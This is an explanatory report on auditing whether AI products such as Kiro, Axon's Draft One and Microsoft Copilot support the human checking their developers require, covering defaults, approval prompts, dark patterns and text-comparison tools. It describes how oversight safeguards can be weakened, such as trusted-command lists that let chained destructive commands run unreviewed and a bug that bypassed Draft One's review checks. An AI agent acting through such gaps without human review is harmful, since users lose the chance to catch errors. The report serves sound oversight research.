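# Measuring whether AI products encourage the human checking their developers say is required

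## What is compared: written requirements and product design

Companies that sell AI systems usually tell customers in writing, for example in terms of use, a manual or a safety page, that a person has to check what the system produces or does. Customers experience the product through its name, advertising, buttons and default settings, which can make checking easy or make it feel pointless. An auditor compares the two to find out whether the product encourages the checking its developer asks for. The methods come partly from psychology and interface research and partly from consumer law.

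Kiro, a programming tool from Amazon Web Services in which an AI agent writes and edits code, is one example. In Kiro's *Autopilot*, a documentation page updated in August 2026, Amazon recommends Supervised mode for new users and for critical or unfamiliar code. In that mode, the agent pauses after each turn in which it edits files so that the user can accept or reject the edits. But Kiro starts in Autopilot mode, where the agent works through a whole task without asking at each step. According to Kiro's *Privacy and security*, changes in Autopilot take effect immediately, without a review step first. New users therefore work without the supervision Amazon recommends for them unless they change the mode.

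Amazon's advice is a mild *stated oversight requirement*, which is a developer's written instruction that a person must or should check, approve or supervise what the system does. Autopilot is a *default*, the setting that applies if the user chooses nothing. A default is a type of *touchpoint*, which is any place where a user encounters a message or design choice that relates to checking. The name "Autopilot" and the switch in the chat window are also touchpoints. The *oversight gap* is the degree to which touchpoints discourage the checking described in the stated requirement.

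The gap is partial in Kiro. Users can view every change, revert them all or interrupt the agent, and in both modes the tool asks before it writes to certain protected files. Amazon's two pages differ on whether commands need approval. One describes an Autopilot agent that runs commands without approval at each step, while according to the other, every command needs approval until the user adds it to a trusted list. Only trying the tool would show which description matches what users experience. The autonomous mode is off by default in the web version of Kiro, so an auditor has to compare the requirement with the default setting separately for each product, even under one brand.

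Draft One, software from Axon that turns body-camera audio into draft police reports, gives clearer examples of some other terms. According to Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026), a police agency can have the software show a pop-up when an officer has changed too little of a draft, while still letting the officer submit it. That is a *nudge*, a choice of presentation or default setting that makes one behaviour more likely without forbidding others. Officers must also type their names under a statement that they have reviewed the report in detail. The typing is *friction*, which is effort or delay that a design adds to an action. *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’* (Constantin, 2026) describes another example, a Face ID check for each purchase that an AI agent makes for a user. Friction of this kind supports checking, but the same effort would discourage it if users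 had to make that effort to reach a review screen.

A *dark pattern* is an interface design that steers, deceives or obstructs users against their own interests or informed choice. Kiro's default does not obviously qualify, since Amazon discloses it and makes the switch easy to see. An oversight gap can exist without a dark pattern, and an audit that checked only for dark patterns would miss it.

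The gap matters because of *overreliance*, which means acting on an AI output or action that is wrong and that a reasonable check would have caught. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and mitigating overreliance is necessary for building human-compatible AI*, argue that overreliance is a behaviour, not a feeling or attitude. A programmer who distrusts a tool but accepts its insecure code to meet a deadline has still over-relied on it. One cause they name is *automation bias*, the tendency to favour an automated system's suggestion over other evidence, sometimes evidence in plain view. Other causes lie in the product, and they argue that a frictionless interface can signal that oversight is unnecessary. Distinguishing overreliance from automation bias matters for measurement because an auditor can observe that someone accepted an error but can only infer the bias behind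 it.

### Four forms of human oversight

"Human oversight" covers several jobs. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines it as deliberate human activity to reduce the risks of an AI system, in which people monitor the system and intervene when needed. The paper distinguishes real-time oversight of single outputs from systemic oversight, where developers watch behaviour in aggregate and retrain or redesign the system, and from compliance oversight, which enforces laws and contracts. The oversight developers ask of ordinary users is nearly always real-time, and it takes four forms.

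A product may require the user to approve each action before it happens. Under "Always ask", the strictest permission level in OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT must request permission before it reads from or changes anything in a connected app. The loosest level lets it perform supported actions without further prompts. According to OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview*, the agents that companies build in their ChatGPT workspaces need human approval by default for actions that write data, but the agent's author can change this.

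Monitoring and interrupting is a different task, in which a person watches the system act and is ready to stop it. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* describes a "watch mode" that requires the user's supervision on certain websites. Reviewing the finished result happens after the work is done but before anyone uses it, as with a police report before submission. Despite its name, Kiro's Supervised mode is closer to this kind of review, because the agent writes its edits to disk first and the tool restores the old files if the user rejects them.

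The fourth form, verifying facts before use, means comparing the result with an independent source, not just reading it carefully. *How to edit in the DAX Copilot desktop application*, Microsoft's instructions for a tool that summarises medical consultations, tells clinicians to check the summary carefully but marks using the transcript to verify details as optional. A clinician who reads a fluent summary without checking the transcript could miss a wrong dose.

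A product can support one form of checking and undercut another. Axon places the transcript beside the draft report, which helps an officer review the draft. But in 2026 it introduced a permission that controls who may view the video, and new user roles lack that permission by default. Officers without it can generate a draft and compare it with the transcript, but not with the recording. If the transcription software gets a word wrong, the draft and the transcript will contain the same error, and the officer will have only memory to check them against.

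### When a requirement is testable

An auditor can test a requirement only if the developer has specified who checks what, when and how. Axon's instructions for Draft One largely specify this. Before copying or submitting the text, and with the transcript at hand, the officer who generated the draft must check it for accuracy, confirm the name and date, add observations that nobody spoke aloud and fill in the bracketed placeholders. Each item suggests a test, such as putting a wrong date into a draft and seeing whether anything on the screen draws the officer's attention to it.

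OpenAI's advice on ChatGPT agent is much looser. OpenAI says it "remains important to monitor" the agent and to exercise care, but doesn't specify what to check, when or how, and it is hard to imagine an observation that would count against this advice. In its terms for Antigravity, a coding product, as they stood in May 2026, Google made users responsible for "exercising judgment and supervision" when they run agents in production environments. This specifies who must supervise and roughly when. Even a short requirement can be testable. For example, OpenAI tells users of connected apps to review the app, the account and the proposed action before they approve a request, and an auditor can check whether the approval card shows all three.

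Vague requirements also burden the people who must carry them out. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) ran four workshops in which computer scientists and psychologists oversaw an AI system that graded student tests. The researchers told participants that university rules required a human to check the grading and identify possible errors, and gave them 82 answers and 20 minutes, or about fifteen seconds an answer. Participants often went through every answer in turn, and found this ineffective and frustrating. Afterwards, they said they needed, among other things, a clear understanding of their role and tasks. The groups were small and the task was staged, so the study is evidence of how people experience a vague duty, but not of how many errors they let through.

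### The chain an auditor must establish

Suppose a developer requires review but users do not carry it out. To link the lack of review to the product's design, and then to a charge of misleading people, an auditor has to establish five things, each with its own kind of evidence.

| Link | Question | Evidence that can answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Words | What does the developer say users must check? | Comparison of terms, manuals, help pages and advertising |
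| Presentation | What does the product show? | Inspection of the interface; scripted tests of the system's replies |
| Behaviour | What do users do? | Usage records; tests with planted errors |
| Cause | Did the design produce that behaviour? | Experiments that vary one feature at a time |
| Deception | Would a reasonable user be misled? | Court and regulator findings, and the consumer evidence behind them |

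In its sales card *Draft One*, Axon tells agencies that officers must review their reports and promises to save officers multiple hours every week. These statements are in tension but don't contradict each other, since reviewing a draft may well take less time than writing a report. Comparing public texts can reveal such a tension but cannot measure its effect.

The presentation is harder to determine because much of it depends on the customer. Axon disables Draft One by default for felony charges and for incidents that ended in an arrest, but agencies can lift both restrictions. Agencies can also turn on a setting that inserts absurd sentences in each draft, such as one about a spy network of trained squirrels, and blocks submission until the officer removes them. Westword (2025), a Denver newspaper, found that the Colorado police departments in Arvada and Westminster had disabled this option,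 while those in Frederick and Wheat Ridge used it. Two officers with the same software and manual may therefore encounter quite different products. The option tests only whether someone has read the draft, because an officer can spot the absurd sentences without watching the footage.

At the third link, the evidence has mostly been missing. In July 2025 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, reported that Draft One kept neither the first draft nor any later version, so no one could tell afterwards what the officer had changed. An Axon product manager had said this was "by design", to spare customers "disclosure headaches". Axon has since added an option to retain original drafts, which is off by default. Draft One's audit trail does let an agency see some relevant behaviour, such as whether an officer changed the incident type to get a draft after the software blocked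 a request.

Retained drafts alone would not show whether an officer who changed nothing had rubber-stamped the draft or had checked a correct one. Ibrahim and colleagues similarly note that research counting how often people accept AI advice cannot separate reliance from independent agreement. Some researchers therefore ask people for their own answer first, then count how often they switch to the AI's. To measure overreliance in particular, an auditor also has to know which outputs were wrong.

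Data on officers' behaviour would not establish its cause either. If officers in Frederick corrected more errors than officers in Arvada, the planted sentences might be the reason, or more careful departments might have chosen to keep the option on. Assigning the setting at random would separate these explanations. Even a proven effect on behaviour would not show whether anybody was misled. In consumer law, that depends largely on the *net impression*, the overall message an ordinary consumer takes from a product's presentation, including the fine print. A trained police officer and a member of the public could take different messages from the same advertisement.

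### Consistency is not safety

A product is consistent when its design supports the checking called for in its documents. It is safe, as used here, when the system and the people around it together allow little harm. A product can be consistent without being safe, and vice versa.

Kiro's trusted-command list illustrates the first possibility. A user can tell the tool to run certain commands without asking, and the tool recognises them only by how they begin. Amazon warns that it does not analyse chained commands, "putting full responsibility on you" to choose patterns carefully. On that description, a user who trusts everything that starts with "npm", the name of a common package manager, has also trusted any destructive command that the agent chains after it. Amazon describes this accurately in its documents and urges caution, so a comparison of text and design would find little wrong, even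 though the danger remains.

In the opposite case, a developer would tell users to approve every action but ship a product that approves harmless actions by itself and interrupts only for risky ones. The product would contradict its manual, but it might still prevent more harm than one that asks about every action, because of *approval fatigue*, the decline in attention to permission requests as they are repeated. *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (OpenAI, 2026) describes safeguards for OpenAI's always-on agents, called dots, that don't depend entirely on the user's attention. Users set limits on what the agents may do alone, and there is "a separate check before dots act". Comparing the *catch rates* of the automated check and a tired person on the same cases would show which performs better. The catch rate is the share of deliberately inserted errors or dangerous actions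 that a reviewer stops.

More human review is not always better. Gaube and colleagues point to evidence that overseers miss errors and sometimes introduce new ones. Features meant to encourage checking can also have the opposite effect. Microsoft warns in its guidance for product builders, the *Overreliance on AI Risk Identification and Mitigation Framework*, that the mere presence of sources can make users trust an answer more. Someone inspecting the interface might credit the product for those sources even though its users checked less. An oversight gap therefore shows only that a product's design is inconsistent with its developer's written requirements. To make a claim about safety, an auditor also needs data on how often reviewers catch errors, or records of harm.

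### Who answers for a skipped check

Many developers hold that informed users are responsible for their own checking. Google's Antigravity terms make the user "solely responsible" for what an agent does. A serious argument for this position is that the user knows what is at stake, while the developer often cannot tell a hobby project from a hospital's software. Prompts that protect a beginner also waste an expert's time, and an adult who has read a plain warning can decide to take the risk. The argument is stronger in police work, because the officer was at the scene and must be willing to testify to the report. Axon maintains that its controls keep officers in the loop and create multiple layers of accountability.

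The rival view is that whoever designs the defaults is responsible for the behaviour those defaults predictably produce. Microsoft partly supports this view, saying that overreliance typically comes from system design that makes errors hard to spot. It also rates the risk higher where an AI can act before the user can review its work. If overreliance is usually unintentional, as Ibrahim and colleagues hold, it is hard to treat each skipped check as a choice. The developer can also see what thousands of users do with a default, which no single user can. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) goes further and calls AI drafting a trap for the police officers who use it. One objection is that a developer held responsible for every careless user might add prompts for everything, which would tire users until the prompts became useless.

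Much of the disagreement depends on what the user was able to do. Faas and colleagues adopt four conditions for an effective overseer from earlier work: the power to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise a problem, control over one's own conduct (which an exhausted person lacks) and the intention to do the job properly. Designers largely determine the first two through the buttons and information they provide, while the intention is mostly up to the user. Self-control depends on both, since a design that asks for approval two hundred times a day helps to exhaust the user. The first position seems right where a user had the means to check, knew that they should and did not bother, but it is much weaker where the product acted before anyone could check.

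In workplaces, the organisation that buys the product also configures it. The police in Arvada, rather than Axon or the officer writing the report, chose to turn off the planted errors. An auditor therefore has to record what the setting at each touchpoint does and who controls it.

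## Comparing texts: terms of use, help pages and advertising

An auditor can begin by collecting dated, public texts about one product and looking for places where they give users different instructions. This takes few resources, and a developer can hardly dispute its own words. For example, comparing the texts about Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant with versions for individuals and for organisations, can reveal a lot, but it is easy to get wrong.

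### Copilot's entertainment clause

In the *Copilot Terms of Use* that took effect on 24 October 2025, Microsoft (2025) told individual users that "Copilot is for entertainment purposes only" and "Don't rely on Copilot for important advice". The same terms contain the usual requirement to "check the information you get from Copilot before you make decisions or act". They also include a section on shopping through Copilot and make users solely responsible for "Actions", the tasks that Copilot carries out for them. The entertainment clause is hard to reconcile with these other provisions, because someone who uses a product purely for amusement has few decisions to check, and most people would not call an assistant that helps them buy things entertainment.

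The clause drew little attention until early April 2026, when users posted it on social media and journalists compared it with Microsoft's advertising. Android Authority's *Microsoft put the same disclaimer on Copilot that a psychic uses* (2026) contrasted it with an advert that promoted using Copilot to come up with business strategies. The Next Web's *Microsoft calls Copilot ‘entertainment only’ while charging $30 a month for it* (2026) noted that Microsoft had for years promoted Copilot as a companion for workers in Word, Excel, PowerPoint and Outlook. Microsoft soon sent Windows Latest (2026) a statement that called the phrase "legacy language" from when Copilot was a search companion in Bing, and said the next update would change it.

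Microsoft's explanation that the wording is a leftover can be checked against older versions of the terms. Its *Bing Conversational Experiences and Image Creator Terms*, which governed the original Bing chatbot, described the service as "for entertainment purposes". The word "only" is newer. ITPro's *'That language is no longer reflective of how Copilot is used today'* found that versions going back to 2023 lacked the exact line, which Microsoft introduced in October 2025. That revision was meant to make the terms "clearer and simpler", and it also added the provisions on Actions and shopping. In other respects it was milder. The Bing terms had told people not to use the service for "advice of any kind", while the new ones warned only about important advice and added the instruction to check. Microsoft had therefore reworked this passage less than six months before it called the wording a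 leftover. Carelessness seems more likely than calculation, though that can't be settled from the texts alone.

An auditor also has to check which product each text covers. The October 2025 terms apply to the Copilot apps and websites for individuals and to conversations with Copilot inside other Microsoft apps. They don't apply to Microsoft 365 Copilot, the version for organisations, unless a particular app or service says they do. The Next Web's headline sets these terms against a price of $30, which is the monthly price of Microsoft 365 Copilot, though the article mentions the exclusion.

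The contradiction was in one respect sharper before October 2025. The last version of the terms before then expressly covered Copilot in Word, PowerPoint and Outlook.com for subscribers to Copilot Pro, a paid plan for individuals. Microsoft was charging these subscribers for an assistant in their word processor while telling them not to use it for advice of any kind.

The products have since become harder to tell apart. *Microsoft begins to merge consumer and enterprise Copilot apps* (Herrera, 2026) reports that Microsoft began to combine the two apps in August 2026, with a colour-coded cue to show users whether they are in a business or a personal account. Microsoft says that the accounts remain separate and that no data flows between them. But one person can now sign in to the same app with both accounts, and Microsoft publishes different documentation for each account type. An auditor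 who records "Copilot" without the account type may compare the wrong documents.

### What Microsoft tells Copilot users now

The October 2025 terms, including the word "only", appear to be still in force. Microsoft changed its Services Agreement, the broader contract for its consumer products, effective 30 September 2026. In its summary of the changes, Microsoft (2026) reports renaming the Copilot section and clarifying which versions of Copilot the agreement covers. It lists no change to the entertainment clause, which is in the separate Copilot terms.

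Microsoft describes the product quite differently in its *Transparency Note for Microsoft Copilot*, dated 18 August 2026 and written for people with personal accounts. The note presents an assistant that takes users "from idea to finished work" (Microsoft, 2026). It can produce spreadsheets and presentations, and a feature called Cowork can send email, schedule meetings and manage files. Microsoft encourages users to review all content before they act on it, and advises people who use agents to monitor the results closely. It also says that Copilot has features designed to minimise the risk of overreliance, including reminders in the interface that it can make mistakes.

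The note is consistent with the instruction in Microsoft's terms to check, although it uses "encourage" where the terms use the stronger "always". It contradicts the entertainment clause. A person with a personal account who reads both documents will find Copilot described as drafting their business correspondence and as being for entertainment only.

In November 2026, Microsoft's Copilot website advertised "One Copilot for every part of your day", with work listed first, and invited visitors to find "trusted information" and get answers that help them make informed decisions. The word "trusted" gives readers a reason to think that somebody has already done the checking. That differs from the message in the terms, even though none of this wording tells anyone to skip a check.

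Other promotional writing supports oversight. Microsoft's *Turn Copilot insights into action with connector write capabilities* (2026) announces that Copilot can create, change and delete information in other applications, and in the same paragraph tells users to review and approve each proposed action. Customers therefore learn about the review step where they first read about the feature. A screenshot shows the tools that make changes set to "Needs approval", though it doesn't establish that this is the default. Auditors should fix the rules for choosing texts before they start reading, because an auditor who collected only embarrassing sentences would miss this instruction.

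### An advertising review of the productivity claims

Researchers can compare adverts with terms of use or with the evidence behind the adverts' claims. The National Advertising Division (NAD) made the second comparison for Copilot in 2025. The NAD is a self-regulatory body for US advertising and part of the non-profit BBB National Programs. Companies follow its recommendations voluntarily.

Microsoft advertised that 67% of users said they were more productive after six weeks with Microsoft 365 Copilot, 70% after ten weeks and 75% after more than ten. The National Advertising Division (NAD) concluded that the underlying study showed that users *perceived* themselves as more productive, which did not adequately support an objective claim about productivity. It recommended that Microsoft drop the claim or disclose its basis. It also recommended that Microsoft clearly disclose any material limits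 on Business Chat, a feature that works across a customer's files and messages. The NAD reasoned that Microsoft used the name Copilot so widely that consumers would not necessarily understand how the products differed. Microsoft disagreed with some of the conclusions but agreed to follow the recommendations.

The review did not concern human oversight, and it covered the version for organisations, to which the entertainment clause does not apply, so it would be wrong to cite it as a finding that Microsoft discouraged checking. Two of its points are still relevant to oversight. Professional reviewers thought the shared name could confuse buyers, so an auditor should not assume that users know which terms cover them. Productivity claims also matter because checking takes time, and a survey of how productive people feel doesn't show whether they counted the time they spent checking, or whether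 they checked at all.

### The Trip Test

Text comparison is more systematic when the auditor fixes the statements in advance and scores each one by the same rule. Ball (2026), in *This Week In AI Docs*, did this for Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, just before it sold shares to the public. She started with its prospectus, the document that describes a company's business and risks to investors. This is a sensible baseline because shareholders may sue a company that leaves out a serious risk, so the company has a strong reason to be specific.

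Ball, who writes a newsletter on software documentation, read the risk section (pages 30 to 123) of the version of the prospectus filed on 17 November 2026. She picked six disclosures that would change a decision by a Claude user, a parent or a business customer, and looked for the same facts in Anthropic's help centre, privacy centre and research pages. A disclosure scored 2 if a page meant for users carried the same specific fact, 1 if users got a weaker version or the fact appeared only on a public research page, and 0 if she found it only in the prospectus.

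Anthropic scored 6 points out of 12. One disclosure scored 2, four scored 1 and one scored 0. The disclosure that scored 2 was the risk that Claude produces false statements, which the help centre explains along with advice to check high-stakes answers. The lower-scoring disclosures included facts about Anthropic's own history. According to Ball, Anthropic told investors in the prospectus that its age checks had let minors through. The help page on age described the detection system and what happens to disabled accounts, but did not mention past failures.

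The total depends heavily on how Ball treated research pages. She gave a research page 1 point even when it contained more detail than the prospectus, reasoning that a user who never lands on it learns nothing. By her account, Anthropic lost points on two rows for this reason. Full marks on those rows would raise the score from 6 to 8, or from 50% to 67%. Under a separate protocol for documentation ethics, Ball gave the same disclosures an overall grade of 68.75%. With only six rows, a single row can change the score by almost 17 percentage points.

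Ball was also the only rater, and she chose the rows herself. She explained her choices and linked to her sources, so readers can repeat the exercise. She also stated that she edits the newsletter with Claude and owns no Anthropic stock. But nobody knows how often a second person would have given the same scores, or how six other disclosures would have scored. A stronger version would draw the rows at random from all the risks that matter to users and have two people score them independently.

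For the study of oversight, the more important limit is that the Trip Test measures only disclosure. A help page could score 2 for a warning about false statements even if the chat window presented every answer in the same confident style. Ball also used his own judgment, not visit data, to decide which pages users land on. The method would still transfer easily to oversight requirements. An auditor could start with the instruction in Microsoft's terms to check before acting, then look for it on the sales page, in the sign-up screens and in the chat window.

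### How privacy researchers turn prose into checkable claims

Six disclosures are few enough to read by hand, but thousands of products have too many documents for that. Privacy researchers faced this problem earlier, because almost every phone app has a privacy policy and few people read them. The researchers built software that reduces each sentence to a small structured record that a computer can compare with others.

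Andow, Mahmud, Wang and colleagues (2019) built *PolicyLint* to find contradictions inside a single policy. It works in roughly five steps:

1. The software splits the policy into sentences and marks the words for types of data, such as "email address", and for recipients, such as "advertisers".
2. It learns which terms include others. From phrases like "personal information such as your email address" in a large collection of policies, it infers that an email address is a kind of personal information.
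3. It uses the grammar of each sentence to extract who collects or shares what, and with whom. It also records negation, since "we share" and "we do not share" are otherwise almost identical.
4. It rewrites the result in a standard form: recipient, collects or does not collect, type of data. "We share your location with advertisers" yields the record that advertisers collect location.
5. It compares the records in pairs. A denial about recipient R and data D conflicts with an assertion about recipient r and data d if r is R or a kind of R, and d is D or a kind of D.

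Under the last rule, "we do not collect personal information" contradicts "we collect your email address". The reverse case, in which a company says it collects personal information but not email addresses, is less serious because the second statement narrows the first and both can be true.

Andow and colleagues ran PolicyLint on the policies of 11,430 Android apps and found contradictions in 14.2% of them. They examined 510 contradictions by hand and found, among other things, that some companies redefined common terms to exclude data most people would call personal. Later work suggests that the tool was wrong fairly often. Cui, Trimananda and colleagues (2023) built *PoliGraph*, which connects statements across a whole policy. It found 40% more statements about data collection than the earlier method, and 97% of the statements it extracted were correct. They also showed that some of PolicyLint's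 contradictions were false alarms, which can happen when software reads sentences in isolation. For example, a promise not to collect data from children doesn't conflict with a statement about collecting it from adults, but the two can look contradictory if the software drops the words about age.

A policy can be free of contradictions and still be false. To test policies against behaviour, Andow and colleagues (2020) presented a second tool, PoliCheck, in *Actions Speak Louder than Words*. They used recordings from apps running on specially modified Android phones, which logged the personal data each app sent and the internet address that received it. PoliCheck identifies the company behind the address and looks for a matching statement in the policy. It then assigns each observed flow of data to one of five classes:

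- **Clear**: the policy discloses this type of data and this recipient in specific terms.
- **Vague**: the policy covers the flow only through a broad term, such as "personal information" or "partners".
- **Omitted**: no statement in the policy covers the flow.
- **Ambiguous**: the policy contains conflicting statements about it.
- **Incorrect**: the policy denies a flow that the recording shows.

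Among 13,796 apps, up to 42.4% had at least one data flow that their policies omitted or described incorrectly. If the researchers had ignored who received the data, they would have wrongly counted up to 38.4% of apps as consistent, for example because a policy disclosed that the developer collected a type of data but left out the advertising company that also received it. In a sample that they checked by hand, about 91% of PoliCheck's classifications were correct. That is accurate enough to estimate how common a problem is across thousands of apps, but not to accuse a particular company without a person reading the policy.

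### An oversight sentence in the same form

An auditor can apply the same procedure to oversight requirements, using different fields. Instead of a recipient and a type of data, the auditor records the product the requirement covers, how strong the requirement is, and the details that make it testable. The table shows these fields for two of Microsoft's sentences about Copilot.

| Field | Instruction to check, from the terms | Description of Cowork, from the transparency note |
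|---|---|---|
| Who | The user | The user |
| Does what | Checks | Reviews and approves |
| Object | Information from Copilot | Sensitive actions |
| When | Before deciding or acting | Before the action happens |
| How | Not specified | Not specified |
| Force | An instruction ("always") | A statement of fact |
| Applies to | Copilot for individuals, October 2025 | Personal accounts, August 2026 |

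The row for force shows a difference from privacy policies. "We do not share your location" is a claim about the company's own conduct, and a recording of network traffic can prove it false. "Check the information" gives the user a duty, so it would not be false even if no user ever checked anything. To test it, the auditor has to derive a condition that the product must meet, for example that Copilot shows the user the sources of an answer before the user can act on it. Deriving the condition takes judgement, and Microsoft could reasonably object that it never promised to meet it.

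The sentence about Cowork is easier to test because Microsoft presents the user's review as part of how the product works. An auditor can ask Cowork to send an email, delete a file and book a meeting, then record whether it stops for approval each time. PoliCheck's classes fit these claims quite well. If Microsoft had listed sending email as a sensitive action and Cowork sent the email without asking, Microsoft's sentence would be *incorrect*. But the transparency note does not define "sensitive", so *vague* would be fairer. Amazon's two conflicting descriptions of whether Kiro's agent needs approval for commands would count as *ambiguous*.

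PolicyLint's rule for contradictions also helps with Microsoft's entertainment clause. The word "only" counts as a denial because it rules out every purpose except entertainment. Drafting a business strategy is work, not entertainment, so the clause strictly conflicts with the advertising. Without "only", the phrase "for entertainment purposes" would not strictly conflict with the advertising by itself, because a product can serve several purposes.

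The rule would miss the phrase "trusted information" because the phrase doesn't deny that checking is needed. Adverts are unlikely to tell customers outright that they needn't check. Marketing that discourages checking usually works by association, through words such as "trusted" or "effortless", which software that looks for opposed statements will miss. A person has to read those lines, or a language model has to sort them under written instructions. Either way, the auditor needs a sample that people have classified independently to measure how often the sorting is wrong.

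Each record should also include a date. Microsoft's explanation of the entertainment clause could be tested only because older versions of its terms survive. Developers often revise help pages without announcing it, and Anthropic has changed the security page for its coding agent Claude Code, so an auditor should save a copy of each page on the day they read it.

### The defence that such terms are standard

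Microsoft's defenders can say that critics have misread a routine legal text. According to The Next Web, legal analysts most often thought that a lawyer had gone too far in trying to limit Microsoft's liability, and Android Authority thought the same. Similar warnings are common in the industry. ITPro noted that xAI and OpenAI ask users not to treat output as their sole source of truth, while Anthropic warns that Claude's outputs may not always be accurate. On this view, terms of use settle who bears the loss when something goes wrong, and advertising describes what the product can do. Microsoft would therefore not contradict itself by promising that Copilot will draft a business plan while declining to guarantee the plan.

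This is a good defence of most of the document. A company that sells a fallible tool ought to say that it is fallible, and it can tell users to check the output while still selling Copilot for work. The defence is much weaker for the entertainment clause, which states what the product is for. ITPro and The Next Web observed that the other developers warn about errors without calling their products entertainment. Microsoft conceded the contradiction when it said that the wording no longer matched how people use Copilot. It didn't defend the phrase as a legal necessity.

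The defence also creates a problem for developers who use it. If everyone understands that the terms are a formality between lawyers, the terms are a poor way to tell users to check anything, and a developer can't point to them as proof that it told users to check. Courts and regulators face a related question when they consider a product's net impression.

The number of people who had read the clause is unknown. It had been in force for more than five months before it spread widely, and a version of the phrase had existed since 2023, which suggests that very few people had read it. A count of readers would not show what they did after reading it. The Next Web cites surveys by the research firm Recon Analytics in which 44.2% of people who had stopped using Copilot gave distrust of its answers as their main reason. Bad answers may have caused that distrust without those people ever opening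 the terms, and they responded by leaving rather than by checking more carefully.

Text comparison can still prove that a developer made incompatible statements about the same product, and when. But a developer can improve its result on this measure without changing the product. Microsoft could remove the clearest contradiction in its Copilot documents by deleting one sentence, and Copilot would still present its answers and ask for approval as it does now.

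## Inspecting interfaces: methods from dark-pattern research

After comparing the texts, an auditor has to open the product and record what users see. Researchers who study dark patterns already do this, mostly on shopping sites and cookie banners. Their methods transfer fairly well to AI products, but the harm is different. Dark patterns on shopping sites usually make shoppers lose money or give up personal data, while the designs this auditor is looking for cause people to skip a check.

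### Classes of dark pattern that affect checking

For years, researchers and regulators kept separate lists of dark patterns, often with different names for the same trick. In 2024, Gray, Santos and colleagues merged ten of these lists in *An Ontology of Dark Patterns Knowledge*. An ontology here is a vocabulary that defines each term and places it under a broader one. Theirs has 64 types on three levels. The top level has five strategies: sneaking, obstruction, interface interference, forced action and social engineering. Obstruction, for example, includes "adding steps", which in turn includes the "privacy maze", which scatters one task over many screens.

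Most of the definitions describe a user expectation and how the design defeats it. "Adding steps" defeats the expectation that a task will take no more steps than the technology requires. Definitions like this suit an oversight audit because the developer has already put the expectation in writing. If the developer tells users in a manual to review every change, users can expect the product to let them do so without having to search.

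Five classes matter most for checking:

| Class | Term in the ontology | How it can discourage checking | What to record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preselection | Bad defaults | The mode that skips approval is already on | Every setting in a new account |
| Prominent "accept" | Visual prominence | A bright "Accept all" button sits beside a faint "Review" link | Size, colour, position and wording of each option |
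| Hidden settings | Hidden information | The switch that requires approval is in a collapsed menu | Screens between the task and the switch |
| Repeated prompting | Nagging | The product keeps suggesting that users turn approvals off | Prompts per session, and whether a refusal lasts |
| Unequal effort | Adding steps, creating barriers | Accepting takes one click and opening the source takes five | Clicks and seconds on each path |

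Like friction, most of these designs can support or discourage checking depending on where they appear. Repeated prompting is the hardest class to judge because requests for approval, such as those from coding agents, are themselves repeated prompts. An auditor therefore has to record whether each design feature supports or discourages checking, as well as its class.

### Crawls and official sweeps

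Mathur, Acar and colleagues published the best-known automated survey, *Dark Patterns at Scale*, in 2019. Their crawler visited about 53,000 product pages on about 11,000 shopping sites, added products to the cart and continued to the checkout, saving the text from each page. Software grouped similar pieces of text, and the researchers checked the groups for dark patterns. They found 1,818 instances on about 11% of the sites and sorted them into 15 types. On 183 sites they found deceptive messages, such as countdown timers for offers that continued after the timer ran out. They also identified 22 outside companies that supplied ready-made dark patterns.

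The 11% is a minimum because the method relies on text and misses patterns based on colour or position. A similar crawl of AI products could find every button labelled "Accept all", but it couldn't detect whether the button beside it was almost invisible.

In early 2024, two international networks of regulators used people instead. For the consumer-protection network, officials from 27 authorities examined 642 websites and apps that sold subscriptions. They found at least one dark pattern on 75.7% of them and two or more on 66.8%. Privacy regulators from 26 authorities examined 1,010 websites and apps and found at least one dark pattern on 97%.

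These percentages differ so much partly because the studies counted different things. The privacy regulators counted long or difficult privacy policies, which more than 89% of the services had. An audit of AI products that counted long terms of use would fail nearly every developer and reveal little about oversight. A more useful model is the regulators' narrower finding that 57% of services made the least private option the most obvious and the easiest to select. An auditor could report the percentage of AI products that do the same with the option to skip review, separately from every other class.

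### Comparing a user's choice with what the system records

A screen can offer a fair choice that the software then ignores. *Do Cookie Banners Respect my Choice?* (Matte, Bielova and Santos, 2020) tested for this in banners that follow a standard from IAB Europe, an advertising trade body. Under this standard, the banner stores the user's decision in a coded form that advertisers can read. The researchers made a choice on the banner and then read what it had stored.

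Among 28,257 European websites, they found 1,426 with such banners. On 141 sites, the banner registered consent before the user had chosen anything. On 236 sites, it preselected options, and on 27 it stored consent even though the user had refused. In detailed tests of 560 sites, 54% had at least one suspected violation. Someone looking only at the screens could have found the preselected options but not the false consent records.

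The same comparison works for AI products. An auditor can count an agent's requests for approval, and can also press the "reject" button, if there is one, and check whether the old file is restored.

Axon's Draft One shows why this is necessary. According to EFF, Axon told the police in Frederick, Colorado, that on at least three occasions a bug had let officers bypass the safeguards against submitting unread drafts. The settings page presumably showed those safeguards as switched on throughout.

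### AI agents as auditors

Crawlers cost little to run but miss a lot, and trained people are slow. In *On the Suitability of LLM-Driven Agents for Dark Pattern Audits*, Sun, Vekaria and Nithyanand (2026) tested whether an AI agent could take over some of the work. Californians have a legal right to request a copy of their data from data brokers, companies that trade in personal information. The researchers examined how hard the brokers' websites made it to submit that request.

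First, a person in California recorded their screen and commented aloud while going through the process at 100 randomly chosen brokers, stopping just before submission. Annotators then used each recording to judge whether the design violated a reasonable expectation of clarity and simplicity and, if so, how it got in the user's way. They did not count friction alone as a dark pattern.

Two annotators labelled the first 20 brokers independently. Their agreement was 52% on Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement. After discussing their differences, they labelled another 20 and reached 74%. One of them then labelled the remaining 60 alone.

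The agent, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-5 model, controlled a web browser and followed the same steps. For each of eight patterns, it had to decide whether the pattern was present, point to the evidence and explain its decision. The researchers compared four sets of instructions:

- With only definitions of the patterns, the agent was right in 70.8% of its decisions.
- When the researchers also told it to act as an auditor, accuracy fell to 63.6%. The agent found more of the real patterns but raised many more false alarms.
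- Worked examples raised accuracy to 83.5%.
- Examples with step-by-step reasoning raised it to 86.7%, though this last gain was too small to rule out chance.

The agent's scores vary widely between patterns, which the average does not show. In the table, precision is the share of the agent's alarms that were correct, and recall is the share of real cases that it found.

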